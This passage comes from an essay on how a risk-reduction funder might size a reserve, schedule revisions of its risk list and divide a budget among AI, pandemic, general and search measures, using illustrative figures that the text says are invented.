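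The first dollars spent on a new risk may well pass this test, because hardly anyone else will be working on it. Later dollars will do less, so this supports keeping a modest reserve rather than saving most of the budget. Investment returns add little, since Ord estimates that they would take two or three decades to double the amount of labour a fund could buy. Growth in AI capacity could matter much more. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year, so a fund that waits may be able to buy far more research, though not more trust or more time to negotiate a treaty.

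A reserve is also useless if its owners can't spend it in time. If 200 days separate a discovery from a weapon, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century, a foundation that makes grants once a year may not make any in that time. The reserve therefore needs a rule, agreed in advance, about who can release money and on what evidence. The reserve should also have an end date, because a group that always expects to know more next year could put off spending forever.

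### When to revise the list

The same compressed timetable gives a way to choose how often to revise a list. Suppose a discovery can come on any day of the year and becomes dangerous 200 days later. With yearly revisions, the chance that the danger arrives before the next revision is

(365 − 200) / 365 = 45%

Revising every six months would always leave some warning, but sometimes less than three weeks. With quarterly revisions, at least 109 days would remain.

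A full revision every quarter would use up much of the search budget. A full revision each year would use less of it, with a short check each quarter in which a few people look at new candidates and at the reasons recorded for earlier exclusions. Some events should also trigger an immediate revision. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people may fail to react to rapid progress if each step looks modest, and suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. A group could use the same sign to switch from yearly to quarterly full revisions.

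The schedule shouldn't assume a particular date for advanced AI. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, but an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. Ord recommends preparing somewhat more for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because people are least ready for it, but not abandoning slow projects such as founding a research field. Anyone revising the schedule should therefore check which grants depend on today's companies, governments and technology, since those grants will lose their value first if AI takes longer.

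### Dividing a budget

A group rarely has to choose only one option. As spending on an option grows, each further dollar usually achieves less. Ord makes the common assumption that the benefit of another dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. The best division then gives each option a share of the budget in proportion to its value, so a small change in an estimate of that value shifts the budget slightly instead of moving all the money.

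A group could divide a budget of $100 million as follows.

1. Decide on a reserve, here $10 million, with a release rule and an end date.
2. For each option, estimate how much risk $1 million would remove if all the options had equal budgets.
3. Multiply by 1 − q, to allow for work that later AI may do anyway.
4. Divide the remaining $90 million in proportion to the results.

In this example, general measures are as effective as in the break-even calculation, and unforeseen risk is 2%. The figure for search assumes that spending $1 million on it gives a 5% chance of finding one of ten equal unforeseen risks, and that people could then remove a quarter of that risk. All the effectiveness figures and values of q are invented.

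| Option | Points removed per $1 million | q | After allowing for q | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific measures on AI | 0.0100 | 20% | 0.0080 | $36 million |
| Specific measures on pandemics | 0.0067 | 30% | 0.0047 | $21 million |
| General measures | 0.0089 | 40% | 0.0053 | $24 million |
| Search | 0.0025 | 20% | 0.0020 | $9 million |

5. Repeat the calculation for the whole range of estimates for unforeseen risk. At 0.6%, search gets $3 million, and at 7% it gets $24 million. General measures get between $23 million and $24 million throughout. Most of their value comes from known risks, and when unforeseen risk is high, search takes a larger share of the money. The probability of the catch-all is therefore mainly useful for setting the search budget.

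6. Subtract what other people already spend. If others spend $90 million on specific measures and $10 million on general ones, and the two are equally valuable, a group with $20 million should put all of it into general measures, because the total for them would still be far below the total for specific measures.

7. Set the date of the next revision, and write down what each grant should have achieved by then.

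The last step needs especially careful work for general measures, because a group can spend money on them for years without learning whether they work. A group that funds an AI adviser for officials could run exercises in which every team faces an invented danger that isn't on any list, but only some teams have the adviser. If those teams don't recognise the danger sooner or respond to it better than the others, the group should lower its estimate of the adviser's effectiveness and move the money elsewhere.

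Other signs of failure show up in the accounts. If several revisions have added new risks but the budget has never changed, the search isn't influencing decisions. If searchers keep finding only new versions of familiar risks, the group needs different people and sources. If the group spends its reserve on routine projects, less will be left for new risks. If the reserve stays untouched when a serious new risk appears, the rule for releasing it is probably too strict. The clearest warning is a serious incident or near miss that belongs in the catch-all. The group should then find out whether somebody had already described the danger, because if so, a larger budget for discovering unforeseen risks would not have helped.
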